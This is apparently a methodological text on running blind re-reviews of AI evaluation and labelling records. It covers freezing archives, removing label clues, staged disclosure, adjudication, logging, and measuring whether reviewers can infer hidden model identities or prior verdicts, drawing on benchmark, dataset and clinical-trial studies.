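Deleting the column that holds the old verdict doesn't always remove the verdict from a record. A file called "run_0412_fail.json" or a folder called "disputed" still reveals it. Much of the work in a blind re-review is therefore removing such clues before anyone reads the records.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the archive and hash every file | Records change or disappear during the audit and nobody notices |
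| 2. Fix the question and the version of the rubric | A new rule passes for a new judgment |
| 3. List every place where a label can sit | A verdict survives where nobody looked |
| 4. Make clean copies with random identifiers, in random order | Reviewers recognise a record by its name or position |
| 5. Give the key to someone who does not review | A reviewer looks up the old verdict |
| 6. Hide the mix of prior labels | Reviewers guess from the proportions |
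| 7. Insert records with known answers | Careless reviewing passes for a clean archive |
| 8. Lock the first judgments | Reviewers revise them after seeing the old labels |
| 9. Reveal further information in stages | Nobody can tell what changed a reviewer's mind |
| 10. Adjudicate disagreements and a sample of agreements | The newer or more senior verdict wins by default, and shared errors go unnoticed |
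| 11. Publish both rounds | Agreement after discussion passes for independent agreement |

### Freezing the archive and the question

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different code. Kim and Lee recorded hashes of the scoring program, analysis script and results for BTS-AgentBench, which tests agents on sensor data from buildings. When they scored the stored transcripts twice, the two outputs matched byte for byte.

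A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the file was complete or accurate at that point. Kim and Lee acknowledge this limit in their own checksums. The frozen archive should also list the runs that produced nothing to review. Kim and Lee's archive lists 1,170 planned runs, of which 1,125 finished. If it omitted the other 45, a later auditor would not know that any sample of transcripts excludes failed runs.

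The question needs the same care, because a single scoring rule can determine the result. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays, companies that resell access to other firms' AI models. The relays claimed to offer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and the researchers compared their answers with those from the official services. One relay was flagged as inconsistent because its Claude answers were right 88.0% of the time, against 96.8% for the official service. When the researchers excluded refusals instead of counting them as wrong, the relay was no longer flagged. Auditors who choose the rule for refusals after seeing the results can therefore pick the one that gives the conclusion they want.

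### Finding the labels

| Where a label can sit | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data fields | "reward: 0", or a second score under an unfamiliar name | Copy only the fields that reviewers need |
| File and folder names | "run_0412_fail.json" | New random names |
| Sort order | All the failures come first | Shuffle the records |
| Comments and highlights | A red row, or an old comment in the file's version history | Export plain text to a new file |
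| Grader messages | "2 of 5 tests failed" at the end of a transcript | Remove them if the agent never saw them |
| Later events | A second attempt, which the system starts only after a fail | Show each attempt separately |

Copying a short list of approved fields is safer than deleting the fields known to be harmful, because an old archive may contain scores that nobody remembers.

Grader messages inside transcripts are harder to handle. If a script added "2 of 5 tests failed" after the agent had stopped, the message is a prior label and the organisers should remove it. If the agent read the message halfway through and rewrote its code in response, the message is part of what happened, and the agent's next steps would seem to make no sense without it. The organisers then have to leave it in and note that reviewers saw it.

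Sorting records can reveal their labels, even when there is a good reason to sort them. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet-1k validation set, which has 50,000 photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "pier" or "sidewinder". Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so annotators worked on groups of related classes and began by studying the images in each class. An annotator who opens a batch of photographs from one snake class has a very good idea of their original label. This isn't a fault in the study, which wasn't meant to be a blind review. A blind audit could still let annotators focus on related classes by grouping images by broad subject and shuffling them within each group.

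The new identifiers should be random, not computed from the old names. If they are hashes of the file names, anyone with a list of those names can hash each one and match the results. The person who holds the key should not review records or answer reviewers' questions about particular records, since an answer can easily contain a hint. Kim and Lee acknowledge that even a perfectly clean copy may have clues in its writing style.

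### Hiding the mix and planting known answers

Knowing the mix of prior labels gives reviewers a hint about the label on every record. If they know that 90% of the records originally passed, and the evidence in one record seems evenly balanced, the odds are nine to one that it passed. When all the records have the same label, as with the 150 computer-use transcripts that had all failed, knowing the mix reveals every label. Organisers should include records with different prior labels and not tell reviewers the proportions.

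Planted records show whether reviewers can find the errors they are looking for. Wu and colleagues also checked whether relays had inserted harmful commands or software packages into their answers. Over two rounds, an automatic screen flagged 107 responses as suspicious, including some from the official services. Two of the researchers reviewed them and judged all 107 harmless, though they initially disagreed about three. This is reassuring, but the reviewers saw no confirmed attacks, so we can't tell whether they would have recognised one. Including a few planted attacks among the 107 would have tested that.

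Planted errors have to be as plausible as real ones, unlike the random error labels in the study of Google's translators. The organisers also need to exclude planted records when they calculate the archive's error rate.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Staged disclosure has a model in forensic science. A fingerprint examiner compares an often smudged or incomplete mark from a crime scene with a clean print from a suspect. An examiner who studies the suspect's print first may begin to see its features in the smudges. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the mark and writes down what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise this analysis afterwards, but only within limits, and must document every change. "Linear" means that the reasoning goes only from the evidence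 to the suspect.

One of the experiments behind this concern closely resembles a retrospective audit. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that each had declared a match about five years earlier. They told the experts that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called it a match. The sample was very small, and no comparison group re-examined old prints without the story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Because the story contradicted the old verdict, the experiment also illustrates how markings can push reviewers away from a prior label.

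An AI audit has more than two things to reveal, so the organisers need a principle for ordering them. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded*, suggest ranking information by how relevant it is, how objective it is and how strongly it could bias the examiner. Applied to an agent transcript, their criteria might give this order:

| Stage | The reviewer sees | If the verdict changes here |
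|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task and the transcript | (This is the first verdict) |
| 2 | The expected answer and the scorer's conditions | The reviewer had misread the task, or had solved it wrongly |
| 3 | The earlier reviewer's comments | The reviewer had overlooked something, or is deferring |
| 4 | The prior label | The reviewer is probably deferring, unless they can give a new reason |

Comments usually reveal the verdict, so the last two stages may have to be combined. The table leaves out the model's name because the name has no bearing on whether the agent did the task. The organisers can reveal the name after the last verdict, if at all.

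At each stage, reviewers should record their verdict, how sure they are, and the decisive message in the transcript. The organisers then lock the entry, for example by hashing it, so that later verdicts add to the file without replacing earlier ones.

Four stages take longer than one. An audit with little money could reveal comments and prior labels only for records where the blind verdict and the prior label disagree, since those disagreements need explaining.

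### Adjudicating and publishing

An adjudicator who knows which verdict is new may favour it because the audit exists to find mistakes in the old one. The organisers can avoid this by presenting the two verdicts as A and B in random order, each with its reasons. They should also include some records on which the verdicts agree, since both can contain the same error, as happened in the CyberGym audit.

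Publishing both rounds means reporting reviewers' first and final verdicts and calculating agreement from the first round, because reviewers who talk until they agree will always reach 100%. Wu and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion and stored the final labels separately from the ones reviewers had submitted.

### What "valid" meant in BTS-AgentBench

Kim and Lee's own review shows that a blind review can go wrong even when nobody sees a label. In their benchmark, an agent answers a simulated operator's questions about a building. The operator might ask for the air pressure in Zone 005 without saying when, so the agent has to ask for the time. The operator then changes the request, asks whether the data are good enough to report, and asks which sensor the answer came from. The scoring program checks whether the agent meets each of these obligations, which Kim and Lee collectively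 call the contract.

They selected 87 of the 1,125 finished transcripts. These included all 14 that the scorer had marked as unverified, and one from each remaining combination of dataset, model, type of task, form of interaction and outcome. The scorer had passed 42 of the 87 and failed 31. Reviewers received cards with the operator's and agent's messages, descriptions of the tools and the tools' results. The cards left out the model's name, the expected answers and the scorer's verdict. Two reviewers judged each transcript on two questions:

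| | Valid | Invalid | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic validity, reviewer 1 | 86 | 1 | 0 |
| Semantic validity, reviewer 2 | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| Contract validity, reviewer 1 | 0 | 2 | 85 |
| Contract validity, reviewer 2 | 86 | 1 | 0 |

Both reviewers called 30 of the scorer's 31 failures semantically valid. "Semantically valid" meant only that selected answers were acceptable as plain language, while the scorer required the agent to meet every obligation. An agent can easily do the first without the second, so the reviewers' judgments don't show that the scorer was wrong about 97% of the failures.

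In one failed run elsewhere in the archive, the operator asked which sensor ranked highest in March and then changed the month to February. The final answer passed, but the agent had checked the data quality of March's top sensor instead of February's. A reader would see nothing wrong in a fluent final report. Kim and Lee found that 123 of the 216 failed runs in the archive had passed the check on the final answer. Across 1,103 quality checks, they found the sensor's exact identifier in the tool records every time, but in the agent's final answer only 106 times. The reviewers' cards included tool results, but to catch this kind of error, reviewers would have had to compare long identifiers from one call to the next.

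The reviewers agreed on the semantic question for 86 of 87 transcripts, but their kappa was 0 because reviewer 2 called every transcript valid, so the same agreement would be expected by chance. They interpreted the contract question differently and agreed on only one transcript. Reviewer 1 left 85 undetermined because some questions about the reference contracts were unresolved, whereas reviewer 2 judged only the items he or she had checked.

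Kim and Lee accept this and use the review to list cases to follow up, without estimating an error rate from it. Reviewer 1 seems to have been the paper's first author, so the rough mix of labels in the sample was probably not hidden from that reviewer either.

Separating the prior label from the standard more clearly would have helped. The scorer's verdict is a prior label, and hiding it was right, but the expected answers are part of the standard the scorer applied. Without them, a reviewer can tell whether a reply is sensible but often not whether it is the reply the task called for. The reviewers could have locked their semantic verdicts first, then received the expected answers and judged each obligation separately. This staged disclosure could have shown which of the 31 failures the scorer had got wrong.

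### The blind sheets in the API-relay audit

The relay audit's reviewers agreed much more often, probably because they only had to decide whether an answer to a question with a known solution was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 had already labelled the answers that a program couldn't score. The review sheets hid Claude's label, the relay's identity, the model it claimed to offer and whether the answer came from an official service.

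The last of these was especially important because the audit compares relays with official services, and a reviewer who distrusts cheap resellers could bias that comparison, much as unblinded assessors did in clinical trials. Wu and colleagues also removed the models' visible reasoning, which could have identified the source. They merged answers to the same question that differed only in capitalization or spacing, so reviewers judged each wording once, even if several services had produced it.

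| Collection | How the two reviewers worked | Answers with two definite labels | Agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | One unaided, one checking a model's labels | 252 | 245 | 0.943 |
| Batch 2 | Both unaided | 103 | 102 | 0.981 |
| Batch 3 | Both unaided | 105 | 105 | 1.000 |
| Second round | Both unaided | 233 | 228 | 0.956 |

In the first batch, one of the two reviewers was not blind and saw the model's labels, though not the other reviewer's. This may be part of why the batch has the lowest agreement. Seeing a label usually makes people agree with it, so any pull was towards the model, which would have lowered agreement between the two reviewers wherever the model and the other reviewer differed. The reviewers were also still working out the rules, such as how to score an answer that gets only part of a two-part question right. They settled these while adjudicating the first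 batch and applied them to the later ones.

Merging identical answers saves work and guarantees consistency, but it also multiplies mistakes. In the first batch, verdicts on 153 distinct answers supplied 557 labels, an average of about 3.6 per answer. In the second round, another 1,011 labels came from answers that reviewers had already settled. A wrong verdict on a common answer affects both the relays and the official service, so the error partly cancels out in the comparison. It would not cancel out in an audit that estimates one system's failure rate.

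Merging can also make it hard to tell which labels people have checked. Wu and colleagues report that when they tried out candidate questions on several models before the main study, they got 480 labels that needed judgment. Only 174 of these matched an answer that people had reviewed, and the other 306 were still the model's own.

### Logging what each reviewer saw

In the relay audit's first batch, two people reviewed every answer, but one of them was reading a model's labels. Reporting only the number of reviewers would have hidden this, so the audit needs an exposure log that records what each reviewer saw for each record and when.

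The construction of *GEB-Bench* shows how much one word can cover. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built this benchmark to test whether models recognise the same abstract pattern, such as recursion or symmetry, in pictures, stories and mathematical statements. They used reviews to screen the items, but the reviewers did not all see the same things:

| Check | The reviewer received | Intended pattern visible? |
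|---|---|---|
| Form of a story | The specification that the story was meant to follow | Yes |
| Content of a picture | The relation that the picture was meant to show | Yes |
| Classification of a story | The story, the list of possible patterns and notes on telling them apart | No |

It is much easier to say yes to "Does this picture show tiling?" than to pick tiling when asked "Which of these 25 patterns does this picture show?" A story passes a blind test if a classifier assigns it to the intended pattern without being told which one that is. A reviewer who approves a picture already knows the intended pattern, so that test is sighted. If the log recorded both only as "reviewed", nobody could later tell which test an item had passed.

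The list of answer options can also affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name the pattern in 210 pictures, once with all 25 patterns to choose from and once with four. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 88.1% with the shorter list, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, rose from 31.0% to 62.9%. Lucky guesses explain part of the rise, since a random guess is right 4% of the time with 25 options and 25% of the time with four. The shorter list also removes some of the patterns that a model might confuse with the right one. A shorter menu of failure categories probably helps human reviewers in the same way, so two audits with different menus may disagree even if their reviewers are equally good.

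A usable log entry would give the record's random identifier, the reviewer, the time, the rubric version, the fields shown, the available options and any earlier contact with the same record. For a judge model, it should also include the exact version. Zhang and colleagues recorded the model names they requested when generating and screening items, but the individual generations have no dated identifier for the version that produced them. If the provider updated a model during the project, nobody could tell which items came before the update and which came after.

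### When the rubric changes

People who relabel data usually find problems with their rules as they work. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every object in a photograph that belonged to an ImageNet class. In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, annotators labelled a minivan and a car wheel that people could recognise only by zooming in. The number of labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked, so the researchers limited the rule to objects that a viewer notices immediately. They also rewrote class names and definitions, and added tags for recurring questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun.

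The rule affects the headline figures. Volkov and colleagues found more than one valid label for 33.3% of the images, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier projects. They attribute the gap to their original instruction to label everything, so it doesn't mean that the earlier annotators missed half of the objects.

Their finding that about 12% of the original labels are wrong needs similar care. It includes the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes, a group that depends on how the project defines those classes. The project had revised some of the definitions, and the 12% is the error rate under the new ones. Many of the errors are plain, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier", but some of the original labels may have been reasonable under the old definitions.

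In the second pass, annotators revisit images with the final guidelines. The researchers also replaced the model suggestions on the screen with those of stronger models and added the original ImageNet annotations, which they had not used before. If an annotator now removes a label, the cause could be the new rule, a new suggestion, the original annotation, or the annotator's own second thoughts. This is a sensible way to produce good labels, but it would be a poor way to measure how often annotators were wrong the first time.

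A change in the number of categories has an effect of its own. *They Are Not the Same* re-examines a dataset in which each earlier remark in a conversation either is or isn't a cause of a speaker's emotion. The researchers added a third category for remarks that help to explain the emotion without causing it. They kept the old labels on file, so the changes are easy to trace:

| Old label | Now "cause" | Now "context" (new category) | Now "neither" |
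|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 90.9% | 8.8% | about 0.3% |
| Not a cause | about 0.4% | 4.6% | 95.0% |

Of the old "cause" labels, 9.1% changed, but this is not an error rate, because nearly all of them moved to a category that the first annotators could not have chosen. Direct reversals are very rare. The new category is also hard to apply consistently. In a blind check of 330 judgments, mostly borderline ones, annotators agreed 82.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.732.

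An auditor can separate labeling errors from the effects of a rubric change by having reviewers judge a sample of records under both versions of the rubric. Suppose 40 of 200 prior labels differ from the new verdicts under version 2, but only 14 differ under version 1. Then 14 is the better estimate of how many labels were wrong by the standard of their time, and most of the rest differ because the rubric changed. Different people should apply the two versions, or the same people some weeks apart, because reviewers' own earlier verdicts can anchor them, as other people's can.

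It takes less work to record facts and decide the verdicts afterwards. Volkov and colleagues tag objects that are prominent, reflected in a mirror or recognisable only by reading text. A user who thinks reflections shouldn't count can drop them without looking at the photographs again. Wu and colleagues recorded refusals separately from wrong answers, so they could report results both with and without refusals counted as wrong. In an agent audit, reviewers might record whether the agent deleted a file, whether it had permission and whether it told the user. If the definition of a failure changes later, the team can apply the new one to the same notes.

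### What has to be kept

An audit is only possible if somebody kept the material before anyone doubted the results. For each record, that means:

- the full prompt as the system received it, including hidden instructions, with every tool call and tool result;
- the exact version and settings of the model;
- the scorer's program or prompt, its version and its complete output, not only the final label;
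- the rubric in force at the time;
- the prior label, with the name of whoever gave it and what they could see;
- a note of any run that failed, refused or never started.

The first item is harder than it sounds. Kim and Lee kept messages, tool results and scores, but caution that they can't confirm from their files every system message the models originally received.

Wu and colleagues withhold the full answers and the reviewers' annotations because these could identify the relays and expose account details. They released anonymous counts and a script that recomputes one of their comparisons, so an outsider can check the arithmetic in that comparison but can't judge the answers again. Where privacy rules out publication, an independent reviewer could still audit the records under a confidentiality agreement.

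The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to log events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation, including test logs and signed test reports, for ten years after the system goes on the market.

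These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed it. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

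Even then, six months of logs may not be enough for a retrospective audit. People often begin to doubt a scorer long after it gave its verdicts, and by then a provider could lawfully have deleted the logs. The Act also requires that logs make it possible to trace things such as risks and the system's operation, but for most systems it doesn't require the full text of prompts and outputs. A log that records only that a system rejected an applicant at 10:42 would not let anyone judge whether the rejection was right.

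## Can reviewers work out what has been hidden?

Taking the names, scores and file names off a record does not stop a reviewer from inferring them. Blinding can still fail in four ways:

- The style of an output can reveal which model wrote it.
- The content can reveal the earlier verdict, as when a user replies "that's still wrong" halfway through a transcript.
- The reviewer may remember the record from an earlier round.
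- The selection can reveal why somebody picked these records, as when every transcript in a batch ends with an error message.

Reviewers can work out what has been hidden in several ways, and a remedy for one may not prevent the others. For example, new reviewers can't remember a record, but they can recognise a model's style as easily as the old reviewers could.

### Style as a signature

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited EmoPrefer, a dataset in which annotators chose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. Seven AI systems had written the descriptions. A simple classifier using only the frequency of words and two-word phrases identified the right system 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

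The annotators' preferences also varied by system, with individual systems winning between 32% and 79% of their comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the descriptions and always picked the system with the better record in the rest of the data. It matched the annotators on 1,073 of 1,625 pairs (66%), so anyone who recognised both systems could have guessed the earlier verdict about two times in three.

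None of this shows that the annotators recognised anything. The classifier was trained on thousands of descriptions labelled with the system's name, and annotators don't normally get such training. A system that writes better descriptions will win more often even when annotators can't tell which system wrote them. Yang and colleagues accept that their results don't show how annotators made their choices.

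Current language models can do something similar with no labelled examples. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) gave five models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked them which AI model had written it, without a list of candidates or web access. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 companies.

| Model that guessed | Right company: Anthropic, OpenAI or Google texts | Right company: texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
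|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

An audit that compares Claude with GPT can't assume that a strong judge model is unable to tell them apart. A comparison of two recent versions of Claude is much safer, since Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A judge can also be consistently wrong. The three best guessers attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude.

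*Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models mostly failed to recognise their own writing and tended to name GPT or Claude whoever the author was, but this reassuring result is out of date. However, Desai and colleagues asked outright who had written each text. A judge asked only to grade an answer may not infer who wrote it, or may do so without this affecting the grade.

The same study suggests that human reviewers may be identifiable from their comments. Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year. It did best with people whose writing was probably in its training data, and it identified none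 of the conference reviewers whose names it rated as completely unfamiliar. An auditor who plans to publish reviewers' comments should not promise well-known reviewers anonymity.

### Whether people can do it too

Few studies have directly measured how well people can identify which model wrote an answer. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, had three orthodontists score 312 answers from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini under anonymous codes. Each orthodontist then saw 30 of the answers again and guessed which model wrote each one, with "unsure" as an option. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with at most 33% expected by chance.

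All three orthodontists did better than chance, so weak recognition seems a fairer reading than Ozcan and Allaf's conclusion that the blinding worked. Together they made about 38 correct guesses out of 90 (the count is approximate because 42% and 38% of 30 are not whole numbers), and luck alone would produce a total that high only about one time in twenty. Their accuracy was still far below 99.5%, even though Gemini's English answers were about twice as long as the others'.

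People's ability to tell machine writing from human writing, which is a different and probably easier task, varies enormously:

- The 1,054 participants studied by Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, could not reliably tell whether a person or a model had written a news text.
- Expert annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) were right 87.6% of the time over about 9,000 examples.
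- Physicians in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* correctly identified 78% of clinicians' answers and 72% of a model's.
- Three evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* recognised at least 98.6% of a chatbot's answers about medicines, which had a median of 186 words against 77 for the physicians' answers.

Reviewers' familiarity with the subject and obvious cues such as length probably explain much of this range. An organiser therefore has to measure the blinding rate on the reviewers and records in their own audit rather than take it from another study.

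Recognizing the source of an answer doesn't always bias reviewers. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants distinguished therapists' answers from a model's at a rate well above chance, but their ability to do so did not significantly predict their ratings. But false author labels did change readers' choices in the experiment with Queneau's stories, so recognition may still bias reviewers in other cases.

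A source is easier to identify from several outputs than from one. *Forty Questions* (2026) put short questions to ten models under code names and compared their one-word answers with stored profiles. The researchers recorded their guesses before reading the key. They identified all ten models with 93 to 96 questions per model, and eight with the best twenty questions. This is another reason to give every record its own code. If all of one system's outputs carry the code "B", a reviewer can learn B's habits over a few dozen records without knowing its name.

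### Content, memory and selection

Some outputs explicitly identify their source. In *MedBot vs RealDoc*, a comparison of physicians' and models' answers to patients, one model wrote in four answers that an AI had produced them. Clues to the earlier verdict are usually less direct. For example, an agent may apologize before starting again. Such clues often have to stay in the record, as do grader messages that the agent has read.

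When the same people review records twice, they may remember them from the first review. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists ten chest X-rays each, without mentioning that a memory test would follow. At least a day later (median 35 hours), each radiologist saw follow-up X-rays of six of the same patients and X-rays of six new patients. The 33 radiologists with complete data said they remembered 50% of the repeated patients, but also 20% of the new ones.

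These figures may understate how well people remember identical records, because the second X-ray was a different image of the same patient. The short interval and the high share of repeats had the opposite effect. The study also measured memory for patients, not for diagnoses, whereas an auditor would most like to know whether reviewers remember their earlier verdicts.

Asking reviewers to set aside records they remember works poorly when repeats are rare. Fink and colleagues calculate that if one X-ray in a set of 100 shows a known patient, only 2.4% of "I remember this" responses will be correct. Reviewers would mostly exclude records they had never seen. The exposure log is a better way to find repeats.

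When records are audited because they look suspicious, what they have in common can reveal the history of the whole batch. Suppose an organiser audits 100 passes because a filter flagged them as doubtful. A reviewer who notices that every answer is confident and slightly off the point may work out both the prior label and the reason for the audit. Mixing in records with other histories makes this harder, but adding even 100 ordinary passes doubles the reading. Instructions such as "We no longer trust the old grader" can also reveal what the organisers expect reviewers to find. A neutral request, such as "please judge these transcripts by the attached rules", avoids this.

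### Testing the blind by asking for guesses

Organisers can test blinding by asking reviewers to guess what was hidden from them. They should do this after reviewers have locked their verdicts and before reviewers see the key. They can ask which system produced the output, what the earlier verdict was, whether the reviewer has seen the record before, and why it might be in the sample. Each question needs a "don't know" option and space to give a reason.

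Asking reviewers after every record to guess what was hidden yields more data but encourages them to look for clues in the next one. Ozcan and Allaf avoid this by returning to a random sample of records at the end.

Clinical trials use the same test, and statisticians have developed several ways to score it. Bang's index, which dates from 2004, gives a figure for each group:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know"

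Suppose 100 records have a prior label of "fail". Reviewers guess "fail" for 50 of them and "pass" for 20, and answer "don't know" for 30. The index is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30. It would be 1 if they guessed all 100 correctly, 0 if they made equal numbers of correct and incorrect guesses, and −1 if they guessed all 100 incorrectly.

With 100 guesses, the 95% confidence interval around 0.30 runs from about 0.15 to 0.45 if the guesses are independent. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) lists 0.2 and 0.3 as customary limits for successful blinding but calls them ad hoc. Both limits lie inside the interval, so this result can't establish whether the blinding succeeded.

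The index can be badly misleading when it is calculated for only one group. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received a sham treatment also believed it was real, giving an index of −0.81. Nearly all the patients gave the same answer whichever treatment they received, so they had not worked out which one it was. A reviewer who assumes that every record in an audit originally failed would produce the same pattern, so organisers should calculate the index separately for prior passes and prior fails.

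Auditors should also calculate the blinding index for each reviewer. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, one assessor answered "I do not know" every time, while another had an index of 0.27 for treated patients and −0.23 for the control group. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* points out that "don't know" may express caution rather than ignorance.

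The index works for two alternatives. With three equally common models, random guessing gives two wrong answers for every right one and an index of −0.33, which would look like successful deception. Kappa is more suitable in such cases, and it was 0.13, 0.07 and 0.20 for the three orthodontists.

In one trial that closely resembles an AI audit, cardiologists reviewed initial assessments of heart function from either an AI system or a sonographer (a specialist in ultrasound imaging), then guessed the source. For the AI's assessments, they guessed correctly 557 times and incorrectly 427 times, and were unsure 756 times. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate an index of 0.07 for the AI group and 0.09 for the sonographers, both small but reliably above zero. Heart measurements probably contain fewer stylistic clues than a page of prose.

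### Correct guesses without a leak

A reviewer can guess correctly just by judging the output well. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers models gave about oral cancer with and without access to the relevant medical guideline. A program removed all citations and references to sources from the answers. Three experts then scored each answer and guessed whether the model had used the guideline. Of 1,498 guesses, 98.5% were correct.

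Vollmer and colleagues conclude that blinding failed. They suggest that some surface clues may have survived the cleaning, and that answers written with the guideline may have been recognizable because they were more complete and better supported. According to an automatic judge, access to the guideline cut the share of answers with invented content from 42% to 4%. An expert could hardly assess accuracy without noticing this difference, and cleaning could not hide it without also hiding what the experts were asked to judge.

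The same thing happens with guesses about prior labels. Assume that half the records truly fail, prior labels are right 90% of the time, and blind reviewers are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If reviewers always guess that the earlier verdict matched their own, they will be correct for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of records. Bang's index is then 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, well above the customary limits, even though no prior labels have leaked.

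An auditor can separate leaks from good judgment by looking only at the records where the reviewer's blind verdict differs from the prior label. In the example, that is 26 records in every 100. Reviewers who guess the prior label from their own verdict will get all of these wrong. If they get many right, they have either learned the label or worked out that the sample consists of suspected errors. For guesses about the model, the auditor can compare outputs that the reviewers scored the same. If reviewers can still tell the models apart, they are using something other than overall quality.

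The reasons reviewers write down also help identify leaks. A reason such as "It puts spaces around its dashes, like Claude" describes a leak, unlike "this was the better answer".

### What the remedies do to the evidence

Using new reviewers and imposing a waiting period are the safest remedies because neither changes the record, but they help only when reviewers might remember a case. Nobody has established how long the wait should be for AI transcripts. Pathologists have waited from a few days to many months before re-reading slides, according to *Validation of digital microscopy*. Reviewers may remember an unusual transcript longer than a routine one. New reviewers don't need a waiting period, though they may know the subject less well.

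Organisers can replace a model's name with "[model]", which usually keeps the record usable. Some studies discard the whole record instead, as *MedBot vs RealDoc* did with its four revealing answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, discards votes in which a model reveals its identity. Discarding records changes the sample, since the discarded answers may differ from the rest.

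Standardising the format is also fairly safe for ordinary prose. Desai and colleagues found that their models associated curly quotation marks with GPT, a mixture of curly and straight ones with Gemini, and spaced dashes with Claude. A program can standardise all of these without changing any claims. But in code, or where the user asked for a particular layout, the format may be part of what the reviewer has to judge.

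Vollmer and colleagues removed citations, which were an obvious clue to which system had written an answer. The original guideline-based system cited sources in 89.3% of its answers, and the others did so in 6.0% to 25.3%. Removing the citations made the experts' task less realistic, because a doctor needs them to check an answer, and the experts still recognised nearly every answer.

Showing reviewers only the final answer from a transcript would remove many clues to what has been hidden, but also most of the evidence of what went wrong. Kim and Lee examined an archive containing 216 failed runs, and the final answer alone revealed every recorded fault in only 14 of them.

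Paraphrasing changes the most and hides less than one might hope. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts by people, with instructions to disguise the author's style and preserve the meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors:

| Texts | Guesser | Author named: original | Author named: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
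| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Paraphrasing probably failed to hide who wrote the papers because it left their subject matter unchanged. In a separate test, Opus 5.5 correctly named an author for 53% of 34 papers from the title and abstract alone. The paraphrasing experiment used human writing, so it doesn't show how well paraphrasing would disguise a model's outputs, which may not focus on particular subjects the way a researcher's papers do.

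Even a paraphrase that completely hid which model wrote an article could spoil the audit, because some of the habits that identify a model also affect the article's quality. Desai and colleagues list habits such as GPT's tendency to hedge claims and point out gaps in the evidence, and Gemini's tendency to invent sources and quotations in news articles. To make the two models indistinguishable, a paraphrase would have to remove some of the differences that the reviewer should be assessing. Yang and colleagues met the same difficulty when they trained a scoring model to ignore length and the systems' win rates. The model's performance fell to about chance, and they caution that the correction may have removed real signs of quality.

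An auditor who still wants to paraphrase should first give the original and paraphrased versions of a sample to different reviewers. If their verdicts differ more often than those of two reviewers who both read the original, the paraphrasing has changed the evidence. In most audits, it is probably better to keep the original wording and report how often reviewers correctly guessed what was hidden.

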